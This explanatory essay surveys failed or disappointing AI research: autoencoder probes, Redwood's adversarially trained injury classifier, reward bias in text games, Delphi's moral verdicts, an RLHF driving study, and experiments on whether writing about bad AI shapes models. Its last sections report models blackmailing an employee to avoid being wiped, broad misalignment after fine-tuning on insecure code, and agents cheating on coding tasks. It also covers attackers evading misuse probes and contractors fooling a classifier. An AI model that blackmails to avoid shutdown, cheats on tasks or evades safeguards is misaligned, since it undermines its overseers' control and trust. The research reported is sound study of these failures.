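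The team had originally trained the autoencoders on general text and not on the model's own conversations, so they might have lacked features for chat. Training new autoencoders on conversations helped, and so did fine-tuning the old ones (training them further on a smaller, chosen set of data), but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Another experiment suggested that some of the remaining gap arose because the autoencoders discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained dense probes on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals, the score on familiar test prompts fell by about 0.002, but the out-of-distribution score fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoders.

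The autoencoders lost, but often by a small margin. With five or more features, the gap to the dense probe was fairly small, and the best single feature after fine-tuning came close to the probe in some out-of-distribution tests. The test also gave autoencoders almost no chance of winning, because no method can score much above 0.999. A harder task would have given them more room to win, though they might also have lost by more.

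Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early run, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which it doubted it would have noticed using linear probes alone. The cleaned data also helped the dense probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates the autoencoders' contribution.

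Smith and colleagues had two possible explanations for the result and could not tell which was right. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could lose. Or their autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. They wrote that autoencoders were not useless and that other people should still work on them, but they no longer expected autoencoders to transform the field and suspected that it had over-invested in them.

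### The same contest on 113 datasets

The DeepMind team said that its own result, from one task on one model, would not have been enough to justify abandoning a research programme. It also relied on negative results from other projects, including the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. That study was much broader, though not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both.

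Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They expected autoencoders to help most when ordinary probes struggle, so they tried training sets as small as two examples, groups of very unequal size, data with up to half the labels flipped, and test data unlike the training data. Their main comparison tested whether someone who chooses the method that does best on validation data would get better results on new data if autoencoder probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes made the overall results slightly worse. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage under the harder conditions either.

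One feature seemed to represent the concept "living room" and detected the phrase in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. It was largely detecting some English words rather than the concept.

Several positive results appeared during the project and then mostly disappeared. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. When the probes could use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%. This looked like a breakthrough, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the baseline access to every token as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), the two lead researchers say that this kept happening and was discouraging because "we really wanted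 SAEs to win". If they had stopped at 19.6%, they could have published what looked like an honest success, much like the fluid dynamics papers that used weak baselines.

A commenter on that post argued that even an ideal autoencoder might lose to a dense probe. The study used the same layer of the model for every task, and the relevant concept might not exist in a simple form there. A dense probe can then combine thousands of weak clues, which a probe with 16 or 128 features cannot do. Someone who replied agreed that the choice of layer probably favoured the dense probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The commenter's general point seems right, so the study is better evidence about whether to use autoencoders for detection than about whether they find real concepts.

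### What DeepMind did next

The DeepMind team moved its effort away from improving autoencoders. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive and models that reason at length before answering. It posted the results as informal notes on a web forum because it did not think they would make a good paper.

By December 2025 the change had become a general policy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to invent new ones only after those have failed. Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

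Google now uses probes to catch people trying to misuse Gemini, its main commercial model, for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes did about as well as a separate language model checking each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a language model for the 8% of prompts that were hardest for the probe to classify, and the probe for the rest, gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

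The same work shows that the earlier score of 0.999 was too encouraging. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A basic linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so a harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 contributes only 0.5% of the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results from designs that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, which are small neural networks rather than simple weighted sums. But attackers who adapted to the new probes got past them nearly as often as before. Probes beat autoencoders at one task in the 2025 test, but these later results show that probes were not reliable.

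### Why the autoencoders failed

Korznikov and colleagues have since looked for the cause, and found evidence that an autoencoder can rebuild activations quite well from the wrong features. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 activations, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four designs of autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

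They also compared ordinary autoencoders trained on real models with versions whose directions had to stay near random starting points. The restricted versions scored almost as well on producing features with a readable meaning (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on changing one fact in a model without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). A feature with a readable meaning may therefore reflect little of the model's own concepts.

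"Near random" can mislead, though, because the closest competitor still had a fair amount of room to learn. Each of its directions could move until its cosine similarity with the starting point (1 means identical, 0 unrelated) fell to 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to one unrelated to the starting point. When the researchers froze the directions, some scores dropped a lot. In one design, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The frozen version could still match a normal autoencoder at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders and say it is not a judgment of the approach itself.

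Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to find which part of the autoencoder was at fault. They replaced the encoder, which picks the active features in a single quick step, with a slower procedure that works out the best combination separately for each input. This did not close the gap as long as they kept the directions the autoencoder had learned (the table D above). When they supplied the true directions in artificial data, the slower procedure recovered the features almost perfectly, so the main fault was in the learned directions. This favours the more hopeful of the DeepMind team's explanations, that better training might help, but it does not show that harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts.

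They also found a limit to linear probes. Suppose a model knows a million concepts and 100 of them are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a suitable non-linear method needs about

100 × ln(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 920

activations to recover them. A method that uses only weighted sums needs about

(100² / ln 100) × ln(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 20,000.

A typical model has about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the non-linear method but not for the linear one. A linear probe that fits its training data perfectly can therefore fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. On real activations from a small Gemma model, the slow procedure with better-learned directions beat a standard autoencoder on all eight datasets tested.

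### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders, which they think are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In the tests that autoencoders lost, the concept was already known, and the task was to detect it or to make the model express it. Simple methods are hard to beat at this. In a study by Wu and colleagues covering 500 concepts, just asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using an autoencoder.

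Their examples include a study that used an autoencoder to suggest which qualities of a news headline attract readers, and produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than other methods did. Researchers at Anthropic used a closely related tool to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, so the model had apparently planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Experiments that altered the model's activity confirmed this. Another group found that people had often preferred toxic responses in the human ratings used for RLHF.

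Errors also do less damage in this kind of work. A researcher can test an autoencoder's suggestion on the data and discard it if it is wrong, whereas a misuse detector with an unreliable feature will keep making mistakes. Such testing is more important given the results with near-random autoencoders, which show that a readable label is weak evidence by itself.

The distinction fits most of the results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, so it needs new tests. Finding flaws in a dataset is a search for something unknown, yet Kantamneni and colleagues eventually matched the autoencoders at it with ordinary probes. However, they had to know roughly what to try, and Kantamneni and Engels say the autoencoders made the work considerably easier. They also think their substitute method might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. They suggest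 a benchmark that requires people to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, which would test this defence of autoencoders more fairly than another comparison on detection tasks. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts, and a company screening prompts for cyberattacks might agree.

In December 2025, DeepMind released a large new set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, but repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given basic research on such tools a lower priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they made the set because many researchers had begun using autoencoders to study how models carry out complicated tasks.

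### Redwood's injury classifier

Not every failure comes with such a clear comparison. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described an attempt to make a classifier extremely reliable. A language model proposed a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of a story, and the classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to anyone. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future safeguard would have to prevent. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a system and developers then train the system on those inputs. It gave its contractors software that helped them rewrite a text until the classifier missed the injury.

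The work was first announced as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI. The paper about the project, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Contractors using the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the adversarial training and 26 minutes after it. On ordinary story prompts, an estimated 0.003% of accepted sentences contained an injury before the training and 0.002% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. A reader asked whether the project had worked, since doubling the time an attacker needs is a small gain for a system that is never supposed to fail.

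In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, published a second account for the team, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). It states that the first post's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood added a notice to the original post. The second account also reported follow-up experiments that made the project look worse. At a cut-off of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of a held-out set of rewritten texts as free of injury, although people had judged that 79% of the similar texts in the training set contained one. Redwood set a much stricter cut-off in use. A team member also took only about 40 minutes to write a sentence containing a gruesome death that the classifier rated as 0.1% likely to describe an injury.

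The team did not think it had shown that adversarial training was ineffective, either. Its models were small, it had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final tools, and most of those examples were borderline cases. Any of these might explain the outcome, so this was an ambiguous failure in Lee's sense. DeepMind's result is easier to interpret because a dense probe succeeded with the same prompts and model, which shows that the task was possible.

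Redwood concluded that it should have collected blatant failures, retrained the classifier after each small batch, and chosen a task in which a model could do harm only through skill, not by misunderstanding a sentence. It moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, to run each round of attack and retraining much faster than it could with paid contractors.

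## Moral bias learned from game scores and human judgements

Redwood's classifier learned a sensible rule imperfectly. A system can also learn just what its training rewards and still behave badly, because the rewards were skewed. This happened, or seemed to happen, in three experiments. Game-playing programs learned from the points in old computer games, a language model learned from crowd workers' opinions about right and wrong, and a simulated car learned from the preferences of two raters. (The text a model reads can skew it too, as can the approval of its users.)

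### How a score can favour harm

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Many game-playing agents estimate the points that will follow from each possible action, giving less weight to points that arrive later. They then pick the action with the highest estimate, which is called Q.

Suppose an agent gets 5 points for obtaining a lamp. It can steal the lamp in one move, or earn it in three by helping the owner. If each move takes 10% off the value of the points, then

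Q(steal) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

Q(help) = 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.65

The agent will steal the lamp even though theft itself earns no points, because stealing is quicker and the score leaves out the owner's loss. A one-point penalty for theft would lower Q(steal) to 3.6, barely enough to reverse the choice. A half-point penalty would lower it only to 4.05, and the agent would still steal.

### Twenty-five text adventures

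In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) searched 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s, for "reward bias", meaning scores that ignore or encourage harmful acts. Players of these games type commands and read what happens. They could earn points for killing a lizard gruesomely but got none for helping an old man. The games deducted no points for blowing pepper in a butler's face, and penalized torture no more than ruffling some leaves.

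To measure the bias, a group of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked each line where something morally significant could happen, so the marks cover scenes that an agent might never reach. For each act, they recorded whether it was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students marked an act if it mattered in at least one of five moral or legal traditions, and marked it as bad even if circumstances might excuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the marks for testing agents and strongly discouraged using them in deployed systems.

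Experts also wrote a route through each game that earned the maximum score with few unnecessary immoral acts. Even on these routes, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. A designer can calculate the same percentage for any training environment (the data, tasks and rewards from which a system learns) without training an agent, by taking the best known route to a high score and finding what share of the rewarded steps do harm.

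The agents were simple by current standards. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggested actions, and the agent learned which to choose. A second language model, trained on examples of right and wrong, provided the correction by rating how immoral each action was. If the rating passed a threshold, the software subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, which in effect banned it. The researchers also tried a milder penalty, subtracting half a point from the reward. They then repeated both methods using the students' marks instead of the second model's ratings, to see how well a perfect moral judge would do.

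| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, choosing among GPT-2's suggestions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on the game's score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Half-point penalty, language model as judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, language model as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Half-point penalty, students' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |
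| Expert route | 14.12 | 100% |

The immorality figure adds up the seriousness of all the harm to others in an episode. With the language model as judge, the ban reduced it from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%, with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly how much larger 3.13 is than 1.90. With the students' marks, the ban removed nearly all the harm, so most of the harm that remained with the model as judge was due to the model, which got only 63.4% of the answers right on a hard test of moral common sense. The half-point penalty reduced harm less than the ban did, even with perfect marks, probably in part because other points could outweigh it, as with the lamp.

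The table gives less support to the idea that game scores taught the agents to do harm. An untrained agent already had an immorality of 2.75, and training raised this by only 14%. The trained agent also earned four times as many points, so it may have reached more scenes in which it could hurt someone. In Starcross, the trained agent's immorality was 10.76, the highest for any game, but it finished with slightly fewer points than it started with, so points are unlikely to explain the harm. The main problem seems to have been that the scores did little to discourage the harmful acts that GPT-2 suggested.

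The finding that agents can behave more morally without losing points may not hold for more skilled agents. Every agent averaged less than 4% of the available points. The expert routes earned all of them but had an immorality score of 14.12, even though the people who wrote them had mostly avoided unnecessary harm. An agent good enough to finish these games would sometimes have to give up points to obey the ban.

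### Delphi

The language model that judged the game actions was trained on ETHICS, a dataset written and labelled partly by crowd workers. ETHICS was also one of five datasets used to train Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put on a public website in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a moral verdict. The verdicts could depend on context. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

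All five datasets drew at least some of their situations from Reddit, and three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the judgements. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, report that the workers were overwhelmingly white and American in the datasets that recorded their demographics.

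This matters because such a model is normally trained to minimise the sum of −log p(j | s) over all the examples, where s is a situation and j is a worker's judgement of it. For a situation that many workers have judged, the sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of their answers.

Suppose two groups disagree about some act. In group A, 75% of people call it wrong, and in group B, 10% do. If 80% of the workers belong to group A, the share of "wrong" answers is

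0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62.

If the website shows the more probable answer, every visitor reads that the act is wrong. With equal numbers of labellers from each group, the share calling it wrong would be 0.425, and every visitor would read that it is okay. The model has learned its data perfectly in both cases, but its verdict depends on who did the labelling, and visitors cannot tell that the labellers disagreed.

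There is some evidence that this happened. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires. Delphi's answers were not fully consistent, but they tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the groups who had labelled its data.

The public found cruder problems almost immediately. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's answers about how much to spend on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers.

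Within days the institute added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards it made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything. By mid-2022 the site carried a warning not to use the model's answers as advice for humans, and it no longer let visitors compare two actions. The institute also replaced version 1.0 of the system.

Delphi had looked good in testing, in which its developers asked three crowd workers whether each answer was plausible and took the majority view. Discover ran an article titled *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. But workers from the same marketplace had supplied the training judgements, so the test could miss a bias common among them. The developers themselves reported some failures, including that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts such as running a red light, which they said being in a hurry should never excuse.

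In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) found that the first Delphi paper used the word "diverse" 16 times but gave no information about the age, sex or background of the workers hired to provide the judgements. Without a record of who judged, a designer who finds a biased answer cannot tell whether the model learned the judgements poorly or accurately reproduced those of an unrepresentative group. More training on the same judgements might fix poor learning, but it would only reinforce a bias the judges shared. The instructions should be recorded too, because Delphi's data mixed morality with other kinds of advice, such as health advice. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy.

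### Whether anyone should have built it

Talat and colleagues (2022) go further and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". The developers had presented Delphi as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a verdict such as "it's okay" tells people what they may do, whatever the developers intended, so the model treats the average opinion as the correct one.

When visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses came very close to the true weight. An average of moral judgements cannot be checked against a measurement, and majorities have supported slavery and the persecution of gay people. In parts of Europe most people still hold prejudiced views of the Roma, which a model trained on local opinion could learn. Societies have changed such views through argument, but Talat and colleagues think an automated verdict leaves nobody to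 argue with, because the crowd workers never saw the new question and the model cannot be held responsible for its answer. These researchers would prefer engineers to build in specific protections, as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics.

The best reply is that people ask machines for moral advice anyway. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Delphi work, opens with the observation that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help make decisions. A chatbot's developer cannot avoid the problem by adding a safeguard, because a user who asks whether to report a colleague will get some answer, and even a refusal may influence what the user does. Somebody has to study what these systems say and where their answers come from, and a public research model is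 a fairly cheap way to do so.

This reply is a better defence of the research than of the website. Delphi could have reported that 62% of the workers asked, most of them white Americans, thought an act was wrong, which would have described their opinions and left the question open. The claim that a verdict shuts down debate also seems too strong for a website that people were free to mock and did mock. It is more convincing for a case Talat and colleagues raise themselves, in which a moral model is built into an autonomous machine and the people affected never see its verdicts.

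### A car that never swerved left

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) describes 200 simulated emergencies in which a self-driving car can no longer avoid a collision by braking. The car has to go straight on, swerve left or swerve right. Software represents each emergency as 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. Under the paper's utilitarian rule, the correct choice is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. This meant swerving left in 100 cases, going straight on in 60 and swerving right in 40.

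The researchers trained one version of the car by RLHF. They showed two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, pairs of outcomes and asked which was more ethical. From the answers they built a reward model, which gives each action a score R such that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If raters prefer going straight to swerving left three times out of four, the difference in R is ln 3, or about 1.1. A car that always picks the highest reward will then go straight every time, even though the raters preferred swerving a quarter of the time. The researchers added a hand-written safety score, but gave it a weight of only 0.3, against 0.7 for R. Leaving aside some rescaling, swerving left would need a lead of about 0.7 × 1.1 / 0.3 ≈ 2.6 on the safety score to overcome the raters' preference.

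The car trained on human ratings chose correctly in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). When the researchers removed the ratings and trained it directly on the outcome score, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded apparent heroism and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the car had faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

The paper's results point at least as strongly to a training fault. The car trained on ratings went straight or swerved right in all 200 cases. Swerving left was correct in exactly half of them, so the car could do no better than one that ignored the pedestrians and always swerved left.

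The paper does not report how many of the 40 test cases called for each action. If the proportions matched the full set, turning left was correct in 20 cases, and the car got 17 of the other 20 right. In that case, it had learned to minimise casualties quite well, except that it never turned left.

A moral preference explains that pattern poorly. Mbrice and colleagues mention omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. But the car did swerve right, which is as much an action as swerving left.

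Heroism is even harder to find in the data, because none of the three actions is defined as self-sacrifice. The utilitarian rule counts pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians would normally be marked correct. The researchers say the car chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the cases. Turning left was the correct action in half the cases, so they may have counted missed left turns as heroism.

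The paper also plots the reward model's score during training against the real outcomes. The score levelled off while the outcomes kept getting worse, which the caption attributes to "overfitting to human preference noise". The paper thus gives two different explanations, noise in the ratings of two people and a shared admiration for heroes.

Two comparisons help to locate the fault. In a "Kantian" version, the correct answer was always to go straight, and the car learned to do so. Mbrice and colleagues take this as evidence that their training software worked, but a car that could not turn left would also have passed. Training directly on the outcome score is more informative, because the car then did learn to turn left. The fault must therefore lie in the ratings or in how the reward model learned from them. Direct training used neither, so it cannot show which was responsible.

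Another run could separate these explanations by training the reward model on computer-generated preferences that always favour fewer casualties. If the car still never turned left, the training method would be at fault. If it did turn left, the problem would lie in the human ratings, which were either biased or too few. A count of how often the two raters preferred each action would also help, but the paper does not include one.

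The gap between 42.5% and 90.3% is an inexact measure of the damage, because one figure is a final test score and the other is a peak. Also, 90.3% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40, 160 or 200, the sizes of the test, training and full sets. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and the directly trained car shows that the task was possible, as the dense probe did in DeepMind's test. Where a direct score exists, a designer who trains a system on human ratings should also train one on that score for comparison.

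### What later work took up

The clearest successor to the Infocom study is MACHIAVELLI (2023), a benchmark that measures the trade-off between earning rewards and behaving ethically. Its authors include Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, who also worked on the Infocom study. Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi, two of Delphi's authors, co-wrote a 2022 paper on aligning agents in interactive stories with social norms.

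The directly trained car was a better comparison than most of the field had used. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed several dozen papers published before January 2024. They found that few teams tested their agents on the same problems, and that most compared an ethical agent only with one that had no ethics. These were weak baselines, like many of those in fluid dynamics. In two of the papers, for example, an agent learned to play a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts was wrong, and a baseline agent without that rule will eat them.

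Most of the reviewed papers also did not specify whose ethics the agent was supposed to follow. Vishwanath and colleagues urged researchers to report this, partly because anyone who builds on a system may unknowingly inherit its authors' assumptions. Mbrice and colleagues did better, reporting that they had only two raters, describing how they chose them, and warning that the results might not apply to anyone else. But they had not kept figures on how often the people applying their rules for correct answers agreed with one another.

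The Delphi team also seems to have changed how it worked. Talat and colleagues had complained that the first paper represented the views of computer scientists almost exclusively, and had recommended that people from several disciplines do this kind of research together. Regina Rini, a philosopher, co-wrote the 2025 version.

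## Whether stories about bad AI make models behave badly

Delphi learned from people hired to judge right and wrong, but a language model also picks up values from text that wasn't written to teach morals. Novels, films and research papers describe machines that deceive or overpower their builders, and some researchers suspect that models learn from these works how an AI is supposed to behave. In 2026 three groups tested this idea and reached different conclusions, and all three published what had failed as well as what had worked.

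### Two earlier findings

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, measured the moral associations in a body of text. They used a program that turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They took a question such as "Should I kill people?" and checked whether its list was closer to the list for "Yes, you should" or "No, you should not":

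score = cos(question, yes) − cos(question, no)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two lists. The researchers averaged the score over ten wordings of the question. "Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" scored −0.047.

They then retrained the program on texts from different periods and ranked the same actions again. In news from 1996–97, "become a good parent" came first. In news from 2008–09 it came ninth, behind "go to work" and "go to school". "Divorce my wife" ranked 28th in books from the 1700s but was among the five worst actions in books from the 1800s.

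Some of the rankings are hard to believe as moral history. In books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" ranked third from the top and "go to church" ranked 110th. "Travel to Germany" ranked second in a collection of religious books and national constitutions, even though the phrase never appears in them. Schramowski and colleagues also found that adding a few compliments could turn a negative score positive. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. The study is good evidence that different texts give a model different associations, but weak evidence about what people once believed, and it did not test what a model would do.

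The other finding did concern behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

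The code in the educational examples was just as insecure, so the models must have learned something from the setting it appeared in. One explanation is that a model infers what sort of assistant would secretly give someone insecure code, and then acts like that assistant in other situations. If so, stories about treacherous AI might have a similar effect.

### Small models trained on good and bad AI

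In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch so they could control the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text, and 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage with more carefully chosen text.

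The team used another AI model to write 4,174 questions, each with a good and a harmful option. In one question, an AI is in charge of designing its successor and must choose between the developers' goals and its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well or badly. These included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

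The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the harmful option. The last column is for models that had also gone through chat training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Matching questions, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
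| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus bad AI throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Web text plus bad AI at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Web text plus good AI throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Web text plus good AI at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Documents about good AI helped a great deal. Documents about bad AI did little harm when Tice and colleagues spread them throughout training, and none on the textbook questions. After chat training, the model whose earlier training included documents about bad AI did better than the one trained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

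The bad documents did much more harm when the team saved them for an extra billion tokens at the end of training, half of which described AI systems misbehaving. This suggests that timing matters a lot, but each result comes from a single training run. The error bars show how much the answers varied with the wording of the questions, and nobody knows how much they would vary if the team trained the same model twice. A full run cost about $35,000.

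The results also bear on whether people should publish failures, because if reading about misbehaving AI made models misbehave, every published safety failure would add to the problem. Tice and colleagues filtered AI out of the web text strictly enough to drop any document that mentioned OpenAI or Redwood Research. Yet once they had added the good documents, filtering made little difference. After chat training, the harmful share was 7% with the filter and 9% without it. In this experiment, adding good examples helped far more than filtering did.

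Two other attempts failed, both reported in the study's appendices. In one, the team added fiction instead of documents matched to the questions. Some of the fiction was classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful, loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. The novels and a second set of stories worked much less well than the matched documents. The team thought that novels might devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that a small model could not apply an example set on a riverboat to a question about designing its successor. It also acknowledged that the matched documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

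In the other attempt, the team tested whether training on documents about good AI protects a model against emergent misalignment. It fine-tuned four of its models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less misaligned than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on documents about good AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

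A question with two options is also an easy test. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, picked the harmful option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. A model can pick the answer that looks good and still cheat on a real task when it has the tools to do so.

### OpenAI's larger test

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents about good AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AI. The third skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened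 or hidden the effect they were looking for.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version trained on text about good AI did best of the three and the one trained on text about bad AI did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven more realistic chat tests. In one, each version wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that had tended to produce deceptive replies. The versions trained on documents about good AI and bad AI did about equally well on five of the seven tests. The good-AI version did better on a test of blackmail, and the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The researchers also gave the models tasks to carry out as agents, including coding problems that they could pass only by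 cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly on these tasks.

Training on documents about good AI and training on documents about bad AI produced nearly the same results. But both versions of the model trained on documents about AI did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without them, and they did much better on the blackmail and well-being tests. Even the documents about bad AI seem to have helped a little. The researchers suggest that documents about AI safety of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily in later training.

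That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The third version got no extra text, so its lower scores might reflect the lack of text on that subject or just less training overall. A fourth version trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped to separate these two causes. OpenAI also ran each version only once, so a gap on a single test could be due to chance.

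The researchers described these negative results as early and listed reasons other attempts might succeed. They had used only one type of document, 340 million tokens might be too few, and documents placed earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. They also worried that a model trained on a lot of text about safety tests might get better at recognising them, which would raise its score without improving its behaviour.

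### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

Anthropic took up the question because of a failure in its own models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes used blackmail. In one test, a model working through a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe.

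Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding such behaviour by accident.
- Claude had picked up the behaviour from other training, such as training in useful skills, and was applying it where it did not belong.
- The safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of chats, so when Claude worked alone with tools it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in a dramatic story.

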